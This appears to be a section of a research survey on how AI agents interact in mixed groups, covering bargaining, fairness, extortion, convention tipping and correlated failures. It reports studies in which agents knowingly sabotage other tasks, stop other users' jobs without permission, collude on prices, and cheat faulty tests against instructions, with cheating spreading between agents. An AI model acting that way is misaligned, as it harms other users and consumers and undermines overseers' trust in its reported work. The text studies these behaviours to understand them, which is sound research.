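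An agent may understand a conflict and interfere anyway, so clearing up a misunderstanding doesn't always prevent harm. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that needed something another task was already using, such as computer memory or a meeting room. They tested 17 models on 268 such conflicts. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the other task failed.

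The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the runs in which they did not explicitly recognise it. Ignorance of the conflict therefore can't be the only cause of interference. This doesn't show that understanding a conflict causes interference, since an agent may have to notice what is in its way before it can remove it. Asking agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the share of runs in which the other task failed by about six percentage points, but hardly changed how often they recognised the conflict. The other task was usually an ordinary program or booking, so these agents mostly had no rival whose motives they could misread.

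### Spotting an unreliable informant

Agents that readily suspect sabotage can still trust information too readily. Anthropic tested this by having a model make 10–15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts were simple scripts, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The model did not know that any scout might be unreliable, but it could discover the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports.

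Suppose two honest scouts report that traffic on a route is moving at 60 kilometres an hour, and a third lies and reports 15. A model that weights all reports equally will average them to 45 and may choose a slower road where traffic moves at 50. A more careful model will detect that one scout repeatedly contradicts the others and start to ignore its reports.

Newer models generally did better. As one scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. These scores measure whether a model makes good decisions despite the lies, not whether it understands that a scout is lying. An honest scout that reported speeds in miles per hour would also keep contradicting the others, and a model that ignored that scout would lose good information because of a difference in units.

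Ignoring whoever disagrees with the majority can also be a mistake. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

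Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting in general would improve their results on one of these tests and worsen them on the other. Mythos 5 did well on both, so a model can get better at doubting liars without getting worse at listening to a lone dissenter.

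## What happens when unlike agents bargain?

Two agents can understand each other and still fail to agree because they want different deals. Suppose A and B can sign one of two contracts. The unequal contract gives A 12 and B 2, and the equal contract gives each of them 6. If they don't sign the same one, each gets 1. An agent that maximises the total insists on the unequal contract, because its total is 14 rather than 12. An agent that maximises the smaller share insists on the equal one. If neither gives way, both get 1, although either contract would have given both more.

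Unlike players in the left-right game, who only want to match, bargaining agents also care which option they agree on, so knowing what the other agent will do is not enough to settle which option they choose.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent's idea of fairness as a welfare function, a formula that scores each outcome for the whole group. Normative disagreement occurs when developers train agents separately with different welfare functions. The table applies three common welfare functions to the two contracts. V is what a player gets, and *d* is what that player gets without a deal.

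| Welfare function | Formula | Unequal contract | Equal contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V_A + V_B | **14** | 12 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of V_A − d_A and V_B − d_B | 1 | **5** |
| Nash | (V_A − d_A) · (V_B − d_B) | 11 | **25** |

All three are impartial, meaning the score stays the same if the players swap places. This rules out some demands. If one deal gives (15, 10) and another gives (1, 11), no impartial function scores the second higher, so B can't appeal to fairness to hold out for 11. Impartiality also settles symmetric games, where each deal has a mirror image, because a fair coin toss between the two is acceptable under every impartial function. In asymmetric games like the contract example, reasonable principles can conflict.

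A humanlike agent and a reward-trained agent could easily clash over the unequal contract. It gives B only 14% of the total, a share that people in the ultimatum game often refuse. An agent trained to maximise the total would probably keep proposing the contract to a partner who kept refusing it.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them in four small games. Two of the games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are bargaining problems. The first is a repeated version of the contract game, where the deals are worth (4, 1) and (2, 2) and a mismatch is worth nothing. In the second, two agents collect coins on a grid. They earn the highest total by always collecting a shared coin together, but this benefits one of them more. An agent that dislikes inequality therefore treats it as fair for the player who benefits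 less to take a private coin now and then.

Some of the agents used a form of tit-for-tat. Each learned to cooperate according to its welfare function and punished partners that seemed to be cheating. These agents usually cooperated with strangers in the games with one obvious solution. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with strangers that had the same welfare function and much worse with strangers that had a different one. Agents trained by another method, with no explicit idea of fairness, had the same trouble in the contract game because separate training runs settled on different deals.

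In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents also misread each other. They punished some actions as cheating even though those actions were fair by the other agent's standard.

The proposed remedy is to give an agent a set of welfare functions it can accept. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour that none of these functions would justify. The table shows coin game scores, where 0 means complete failure and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two functions.

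| First player | Second player: total only | Second player: less inequality only | Second player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two inflexible agents coordinated badly in one arrangement (0.12) but well when they swapped places (0.92), probably because the first player gains more from the shared coin. A first player that cares only about the total punishes the other for taking private coins. A first player that dislikes inequality would allow the other to take them, but a partner that cares only about the total doesn't try. In the arrangement that went badly, making either agent flexible recovered most of the loss.

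Flexibility can leave an agent worse off, however. If A will accept either contract and B insists on the equal one, A gets 6, when a stubborn A might have got 12 from a more flexible B. Each developer would therefore like its own agent to be stubborn and the other agent to be flexible. If both developers build stubborn agents, each agent gets 1. Stastny and colleagues show that any agent that reaches efficient deals with every kind of partner can be exploited by some of them.

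The agents in these experiments also knew each other's rewards. Real negotiators often hide theirs, which makes it harder to tell whether the other side is greedy or has a different idea of fairness.

### People, language models and calculators trade chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu et al., 2026) compares how people and two kinds of AI agent bargain when they don't know what the others want. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour, and a game has two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player's value for every other colour is set at random between 10 cents and $1, and only that player knows it.

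Three players take turns offering to trade some chips of one colour for some of another, and each gets three turns. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents, another values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If the first player gives the second a blue chip for a green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40.

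The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States to play two games in groups of three. Players received their gains from one of the games as a bonus, so they had a reason to bargain well. The researchers then ran the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of Bayesian agents.

One agent is a Bayesian program written for this game. It assigns a probability to every combination of values the other players might have, and assumes they accept any trade that earns them money. It makes the offer with the highest expected profit, allowing for the chance that nobody accepts. After each response, it rules out the values that would have led to a different response. An earlier section described this method of keeping a list of partner types, and here the types are the possible values.

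The researchers judged the results against the largest total gain that any set of trades could produce without leaving a player worse off. Players would need to know one another's values to reach this maximum. The table shows how much of it each kind of group achieved, then describes the accepted offers in the three-colour game.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Proposer's average gain | Chips given per chip received |
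|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o and people did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences in their results, but they bargained differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, which looks fair even though the chips may differ in value. GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it received and gained little from its own offers. Other GPT-4o agents readily accepted these offers, but the proposers sometimes used up chips that they could have traded more profitably later.

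Bayesian agents asked for much more than the others did, and the others often refused. The Bayesian agents still did best overall, although their lead over people was not significant in the two-colour game (p = .65). Refusals did them little harm, because they learned something about the others' values from each one. They also accepted every profitable offer they could, while people sometimes declined profitable trades and never got as good a chance again.

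Qian and colleagues also tried two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. In about 90% of their offers, the models proposed swapping one chip for one other. Judged only by the ratio of chips, they look even fairer than people, but they traded so few chips at a time that they earned much less.

### What might happen in a mixed group

Every group in the chip game contained only one kind of player, so any claim about mixed groups is an inference. GPT-4o would probably lose out in a mixed group. When it plays with copies of itself, each copy gives chips away on its own turn and gets chips back on the others' turns. People and Bayesian agents would accept its generous offers without making equally generous ones in return.

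The Bayesian agents would probably do worse with people than with one another. They assume that everyone accepts a profitable trade, which is true of their copies but not of people. Suppose a Bayesian agent offers a person five blue chips for eight green ones, and the person values blue chips at 90 cents each. The person would receive chips worth $4.50 for chips worth $4.00, but might refuse because eight for five looks unfair. The agent would conclude that the person values blue chips at no more than 80 cents, permanently ruling out the true value and basing its later offers on that mistake.

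Qian and colleagues speculate that mixing could also change how people behave. People who learn that language models give in easily might start to make tougher demands. People who often deal with agents that demand as much as possible might stop making fair offers, even to one another. The study can't test either idea, and its main language models date from 2024.

### Stronger and weaker language models

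Some experiments have put unequal agents in the same negotiation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what price and in what style. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the one market where the employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

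The researchers ran three other versions of the market. In two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average (p = .001). For items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

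The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Among 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Fairness ratings are therefore a poor way to detect that an agent is losing its user money.

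Project Deal used only Claude models, which probably bargain in similar ways. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations, some of them between models from different companies. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew the demand for the product.

More capable models created more value. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. But capability poorly predicted which side got the larger share. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the gains for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. All of them had the same kind of instructions, so the split seems to depend on the model family.

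Those habits mattered in mixed pairs. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to models from other companies, which made it the weakest seller despite its general ability. Google's strongest model kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model got slightly better terms. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Anthropic's finding that the stronger agent wins may therefore hold only between models with similar bargaining habits. However, an older test, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), found that stronger models generally got better prices across companies, and that the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer.

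Language models also adjust little to the other side. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models against six kinds of opponent. Differences between the models explained two to eight times as much of the variation in bargaining style as differences between the opponents. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the models' bargaining power by changing the time pressure and the quality of each side's alternative if talks failed. The models tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position, even though a negotiator with a good alternative can hold out. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices.

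This could make language models easy to predict for an agent that has met the same model before, but also easy to exploit.

The evidence is mixed on whether users can fix this with instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the prices it got, once the researchers controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the prompt's information about each side's patience explained about 90% of the variation in shares that the design could account for. Telling an agent how much it loses by waiting changes which offers it should accept, while telling it to be tough may change little besides its tone. Liang and Xu also cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which the strategies people wrote into their prompts were a central influence on the results.

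None of this shows how well people bargain with AI agents themselves. Liang and Xu describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people played retailers and language models played their suppliers. Many of the patterns matched those between two people, but the models bargained reliably only after being told the lowest profit they should accept. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites other studies, some of which found that people negotiate with AI much as they do with each other, while others found important differences.

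### When losses weigh more than gains

People may also bargain differently from reward-trained agents because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on how people choose between gambles, describes this with a formula. If *r* is the reference point, meaning the result that a person treats as neutral, the value of an outcome *x* is

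(x − r)^0.88 if *x* is at least *r*,

−2.25 · (r − x)^0.88 if *x* is below *r*.

The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. With the usual settings, a 1% chance of a gain counts as if it were about 5.5%.

An agent that maximises expected value would be indifferent to a coin toss that wins or loses $100. Someone who follows prospect theory would turn it down, and would risk the $100 only if the possible win were at least about $250, even without the theory's adjustment for probabilities.

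The reference point matters a lot in bargaining. Suppose A can accept the equal contract and get 6, or hold out for the unequal one and get 12 if B gives in and 1 if not. An expected-value maximiser holds out if it thinks B will give in with a probability above 5/11, or about 45%. Now suppose A is a person who follows the formula above, again without the probability adjustment.

- If A treats 6 as normal, holding out risks a loss of 5 to gain 6. A needs a chance of about 66%.
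- If A has come to expect 12, accepting 6 already feels like a loss. A holds out if the chance is above about 41%.

Loss aversion can make a person give in sooner or hold out longer than a value-maximising agent would. To predict a person's behaviour, an agent needs to know what that person expects, as well as how much they dislike losses.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) used this theory to simulate contests between people and AI. The simulated AI learned by trial and error to maximise its average reward. One kind of simulated human learned in the same way but chose its actions with the prospect-theory formula. The other, called the aware human, knew all the payoffs from the start and didn't learn. The study paired these agents in every combination in seven two-player games. It also varied whether learners could remember the last two rounds,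 and whether the simulated humans based their reference point on their own recent results, what they expected or what the opponent had been earning.

In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairs learned to defect. In Battle of the Sexes, two aware humans each insisted on their favourite meeting place and never met, but an aware human did well against a learner because the learner gave in. Against the AI without memory, learning humans often conceded about 90% of the time. The rest of the time, they tried for their own favourite and earned nothing.

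In the game of Chicken, each player can yield or drive straight, and both lose 10 if neither yields. Two aware humans crashed every time. Learning humans did better than the AI in some versions of the game and struggled in others. Across all seven games, neither kind of agent had a clear advantage.

These simulations can show that loss aversion sometimes changes what learning agents settle on. They are very weak evidence about real people, and Waldner and colleagues say that they did not intend to predict how people behave. The aware human is stubborn because it assumes that the opponent will give the best reply to each of its actions, and then picks the action with the best result for itself. This rule does not come from prospect theory. In Battle of the Sexes and Chicken, an expected-value maximiser following the same rule would have insisted and crashed just as often, whereas a real driver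 would presumably change course after a few crashes.

### Extortion, and how it can lead to cooperation

In the simulations, a stubborn player gained from an opponent that adapted to it. A cleverer form of this is extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. An extortionist can use this rule:

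| What happened last round | Chance that the extortionist cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% |
| Only the extortionist cooperated | 50% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 27% |
| Both defected | 0% |

A partner earns 1 point per round if it always defects and about 1.9 if it always cooperates, while the extortionist then earns 3.7. Cooperating is therefore the partner's best response, but for every point it earns above 1, the extortionist earns three above 1.

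An agent that works out how its partner plays and then chooses the best response will accept this bargain. Methods that help an agent adapt to a partner with the same goal can therefore allow a partner with conflicting interests to exploit it.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this weakness can also lead agents to cooperate. They trained neural networks to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

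Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had. They had to work it out from the opponent's moves, and they could change how they played during the game without any change to the network, which is called in-context learning. With this mixture of opponents, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. This happened with two training methods, including a standard kind of reinforcement learning in which each agent pursues only its own reward.

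Weis and colleagues then separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to recognise an opponent's strategy within a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing in a way that made cooperation the frozen agent's best response and then taking more than an equal share.
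3. They paired two of these extortionists and let both continue to learn. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more, first within a game and then, as training continued, from one game to the next. They finished by cooperating.

In the mixed pool, the fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, which lets other learning agents influence them.

Either of two changes to the training led the agents to defect instead of cooperate. Agents that trained only with another learning agent defected because they had no varied opponents to learn to recognise. Agents also defected when the researchers told them at the start of each game whether their opponent was another learner or, if not, which fixed strategy it used. Agents with this information don't need to work out the opponent's strategy from its moves, and they can learn a separate way of playing against other learners, which presumably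 gives those learners less influence over them.

An earlier section suggested that a trustworthy label could help agents with a shared goal to coordinate. In this experiment, accurate information about the opponent hurt cooperation, which had depended on the agents' uncertainty. This does not mean that labels always hurt in mixed-motive games. The agents had the information throughout their training, so the experiment doesn't show how a label would affect agents that had already learned to cooperate without one.

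The experiment also covers only one small game between AI agents, and the random strategies were not meant to resemble people. Extortion might be less effective against human partners. Someone who turns down low offers in the ultimatum game might also keep defecting against an extortionist, even though cooperating would bring a higher payoff. An agent trained with human proxies that behave this way might learn to ask for less from the start, but the study did not test this.

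## What happens as the mix of agents changes?

Drivers and sellers deal with many other agents, and the mix changes as people adopt new systems. When agents gain by matching one another, a growing minority can draw the rest to its convention and leave behind any agent that can't change. When they gain by doing different things, such as taking different roads, a mixed group can do much better than a group of identical agents.

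### The tipping point

Suppose everyone in a town follows the same convention, and then a company brings in agents that follow another. When two agents meet, each earns 1 if they match on the human convention, *b* if they match on the other one, and nothing if they don't match. If a share *p* of the population follows the other convention and agents meet at random, following the human convention earns 1 − *p* on average and following the other earns *bp*. An adaptive agent gains by switching when *bp* is more than 1 − *p*, which means

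p > 1 / (1 + b).

The tipping point is 50% if the two conventions are equally good, 40% if the newcomers' convention has a payoff of 1.5, and 25% if it has a payoff of 3. Each agent that switches raises *p* and makes switching more attractive to the next one, so all the adaptive agents end up using the same convention.

Agents that can't adapt earn less as a result. The table shows average earnings when *b* is 1.5 and the newcomers have reached 45% of the population.

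| Kind of agent | Share | Before the others switch | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 45% | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive agents | 35% | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| Humanlike agents that can't adapt | 20% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The switch raises the population's average earnings, but only to a level no higher than the 1 that everyone earned before the newcomers arrived. The agents that can't adapt lose almost two-thirds of their earnings, much like the lone agents in Diplomacy that did badly among six copies of another agent. The switch is also hard to reverse, because the adaptive agents would return to the human convention only if the share of agents following it rose above 60%. If the newcomers had stopped at 35%, the adaptive agents would have earned 0.65 by staying and 0.53 by switching, so they would have stayed and the mismatches would have continued.

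The model makes the simplifying assumptions that agents know *p*, can switch conventions without penalty, follow only one at a time and meet at random. An agent that could recognise its partner's type might use both conventions. If an agent always deals with the same six neighbours, three newcomers among them are enough to make it switch, even if newcomers are rare elsewhere. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites work showing that the tipping point depends on how agents meet in groups, and experiments in which measurable features of a population predicted the tipping point.

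### Committed minorities

Researchers test tipping points by letting a group settle on a convention and then adding a committed minority, whose members always use a different one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites laboratory experiments in which a minority of about 25% was enough to change a convention among people. Participants earned the same for matching on either convention, so the formula would put the tipping point at 50%.

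Chance and short memories could explain part of the gap. Suppose each adaptive agent follows whichever convention it met more often in its last five meetings, and a quarter of the population is committed to the new one. About 10% of the adaptive agents will by chance have met the new convention at least three times and will switch to it, which raises the new convention's share of the population to about 33%. At that share, about 20% of the adaptive agents will have met it at least three times, and the process continues until nearly everyone has switched. Under this rule, any committed minority above about 17% would eventually have the same effect.

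Ashery and colleagues ran the test with groups of 24 or 48 copies of a language model. The copies played the name-matching game described earlier, with two names instead of ten. The share of committed agents needed to make a group abandon a name ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one of the names without any committed agents.

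The copies shared a preference that did not show in their first choices. Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked the names M and Q about equally often. But after two failures, an agent that had said M and then Q picked M 85% of the time, while an agent that had said Q and then M picked Q only 45% of the time. Without a preference, the two rates would have been equal. Such a preference acts like a change in *b*. The formula would give a tipping point of 2% if matching on the new name earned 49 times as much reward, although both names earned the same.

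Bin Tareaf tested whether minorities of 10–40% could overturn conventions formed by agents running on nine smaller models. The conventions changed at 20% for two models, at 30% for two and at 40% for three, but did not change even at 40% for the other two. Larger groups may not be harder to sway. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that, in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size.

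These experiments show that a committed minority can overturn a convention among language models, but the 25% threshold found in groups of people is a poor guide to how large that minority must be. Each group contained copies of a single model, so the results also can't show how large a minority would be needed in a group that mixes people and different models.

### Artificial agents in groups of people

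A few artificial agents can help a group without introducing a new convention. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment published in 2017 in which a small share of bots that behaved randomly helped networks of people coordinate. Randomness can move a group out of an arrangement that nobody can improve alone. The two agents in an earlier section that kept switching sides at the same time had a similar problem, and random choices let them match. The paper also cites an experiment in which agents that always cooperated sustained cooperation among people who might otherwise have defected.

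But a single agent may have little effect when nobody can tell what it does. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) analysed the choices of 236 people who played a public goods game in groups of three people and one scripted bot. Each game lasted ten rounds, and every player had 100 tokens a round. The researchers told some groups that the bot was an AI and others that it was human. Players saw only the group's total contribution.

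The label made no detectable difference to how much people gave, and a statistical test ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens. The bot's behaviour made no clear difference either, even though one version always gave everything and another always gave nothing. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, but two of those others were people, which diluted the bot's influence. The results might change if people could see each player's contribution or if bots were in the majority. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines.

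Adding bots to a network increases cooperation only up to a point, according to a mathematical model in Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*. In the model, simulated individuals play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network and tend to copy whoever earns more. Bots that reward cooperators and punish defectors help cooperation spread. Even bots that do nothing help a little, because they separate cooperators from defectors who would exploit them. But too many bots also separate cooperators from one another. In the simulations, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40–50% of the network.

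Helpful agents may also benefit others more than they benefit their owners. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) gives the example of two households that want to run an appliance at the same time of day. If both do, the high demand raises the price and each pays $500. If one moves to another time, its electricity and inconvenience cost it $550 in total, while the other pays only $250. Neither gains by moving alone, but if they took turns, the average cost to each would be $400.

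Perera and colleagues designed agents that receive an extra internal reward for giving way when this goes with lower costs for themselves and the others. They need to know only total demand and prices. In a simplified game with two households, each has an average cost of 1 if both insist on their favourite time. If only one household has such an agent, and that agent gives way first, the model's formulas give these average costs, with later rounds counting less because the game may end before they happen.

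| Chance of another round | Household with the agent | Household without it |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Both households save money, so adopting the agent does no harm. But when the game is likely to end soon, the household without the agent gets almost all the savings. These results come from theory and simulation. Real people might refuse to take turns, or exploit an agent that gives way.

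### Copies that fail together

If most people use agents built on the same model, the population may have less variety than it appears to. In Anthropic's tests, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their own branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which badly reduced their rewards. In a test with limited computing capacity, agents flooded the system with job requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117.

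Similarity can also weaken competition. Anthropic gave groups of three to eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct communication, they colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public board.

Price matching works because it removes the reward for undercutting. Suppose two sellers buy a product for $10, sell it for $15 and split 100 customers equally, so each earns $250 a round. If one cuts its price to $14, it wins all the customers and earns $400. But if the other matches the cut in the next round, each earns only $200 from then on. After three rounds at the lower price, the first seller has lost the extra $150 it gained. A seller that expects an instant match has little reason to cut its price, even if the two have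 never exchanged a message.

A market with several kinds of seller might be more likely to include one that keeps undercutting the others, but sellers of different kinds could also learn to match prices. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different information and won't all be Claude models.

### When mixing helps

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested mixed groups. Players repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of players on the same road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

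The researchers first used groups of 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded, trips averaged 64 minutes. They then added a warning that many drivers might switch to that road. About 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. Any one agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching, but none of the ten groups broke out of this pattern in 100 rounds.

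People who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Some usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, so their habits may have balanced out. The researchers then put 240 people in groups of 20 with 5, 10 or 15 of the agents. The table shows average trip times in minutes. Its first and last rows come from separate experiments.

| Agents among 20 players | Everyone | People | Agents |
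|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 62 | – |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 |
| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 |

As the number of agents rose, more people took the road that the agents avoided. This kept the average travel time down, but the agents had longer trips than the people. With 15 agents in the group, someone who let an agent choose the road would have travelled almost twice as long as someone who chose for themselves.

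Some of this failure was specific to the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. The experiment is also far simpler than real traffic, where drivers have more routes and can see a queue ahead.

Giving copies of an agent different information can make their choices more varied without adding a second kind of agent. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to only 5 of 20 agents and told the rest the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no agent got the warning and 95 when all did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two resources. To complete all eight available jobs, a group had to send at least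 six requests to one resource and at least two to the other. When each agent saw a different random number in its instructions, nine of 24 groups completed every job. The total number of requests to each resource hardly changed, so the random numbers helped by changing how choices varied within each group.

Variety can also support cooperation, as it did when agents trained with a mixture of opponents. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) found that cooperation in a simulated prisoner's dilemma nearly always died out when agents could only move or copy their most successful neighbour, but survived when they could also stay as they were.

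But when agents need to make matching choices, variety causes the mismatches seen in the tipping-point model. Whether a mixture reduces shared failures or makes coordination harder therefore depends on the task. One population can face both kinds of task, as when drivers need to keep to the same side of the road but spread out over different routes.

### How cheating spreads

A habit can also spread when agents gain nothing by matching each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by writing code to fit the test, which their instructions forbade. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only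 honest work.

Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The rejected examples may still have shown them a method that worked. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem (70% compared with 32%). This difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the rest, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had at least one cheating neighbour and 2% of the time if they had none.

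This differs from the tipping-point model, where a small minority can't spread its convention because agents don't benefit from matching so few others. An agent that wants to pass a test gains from cheating regardless of how many others cheat, so one example can be enough for cheating to spread.

Changing the mix of agents might still slow the spread of cheating. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But each of Vaid's networks used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents like Claude Opus 5.5 would protect the others. The models' ranking may also depend on the task, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

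### One agent per user, or one for everyone

Even identical agents can get in each other's way if they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team of agents each serving one user. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result when the separate agents could message one another. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made room for them got a new one.

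| What the users shared | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI computing | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged a group meal, a restaurant table or a trip, and one user had a special request. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents.

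The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In group bookings, the agent that made the final booking had almost always been sent the special request, but it had the message in view only about half to two-thirds of the time.

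More communication did not always help. In the clinic runs that allowed a comparison, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Agents without direct messages could still share information through patients' notes and the calendar.

The shared agent could see everyone's requests at once and put the most valuable work first. That is useful when users share a calendar, but it would be harmful among competing sellers, because one agent setting all their prices could keep them high without having to match them.

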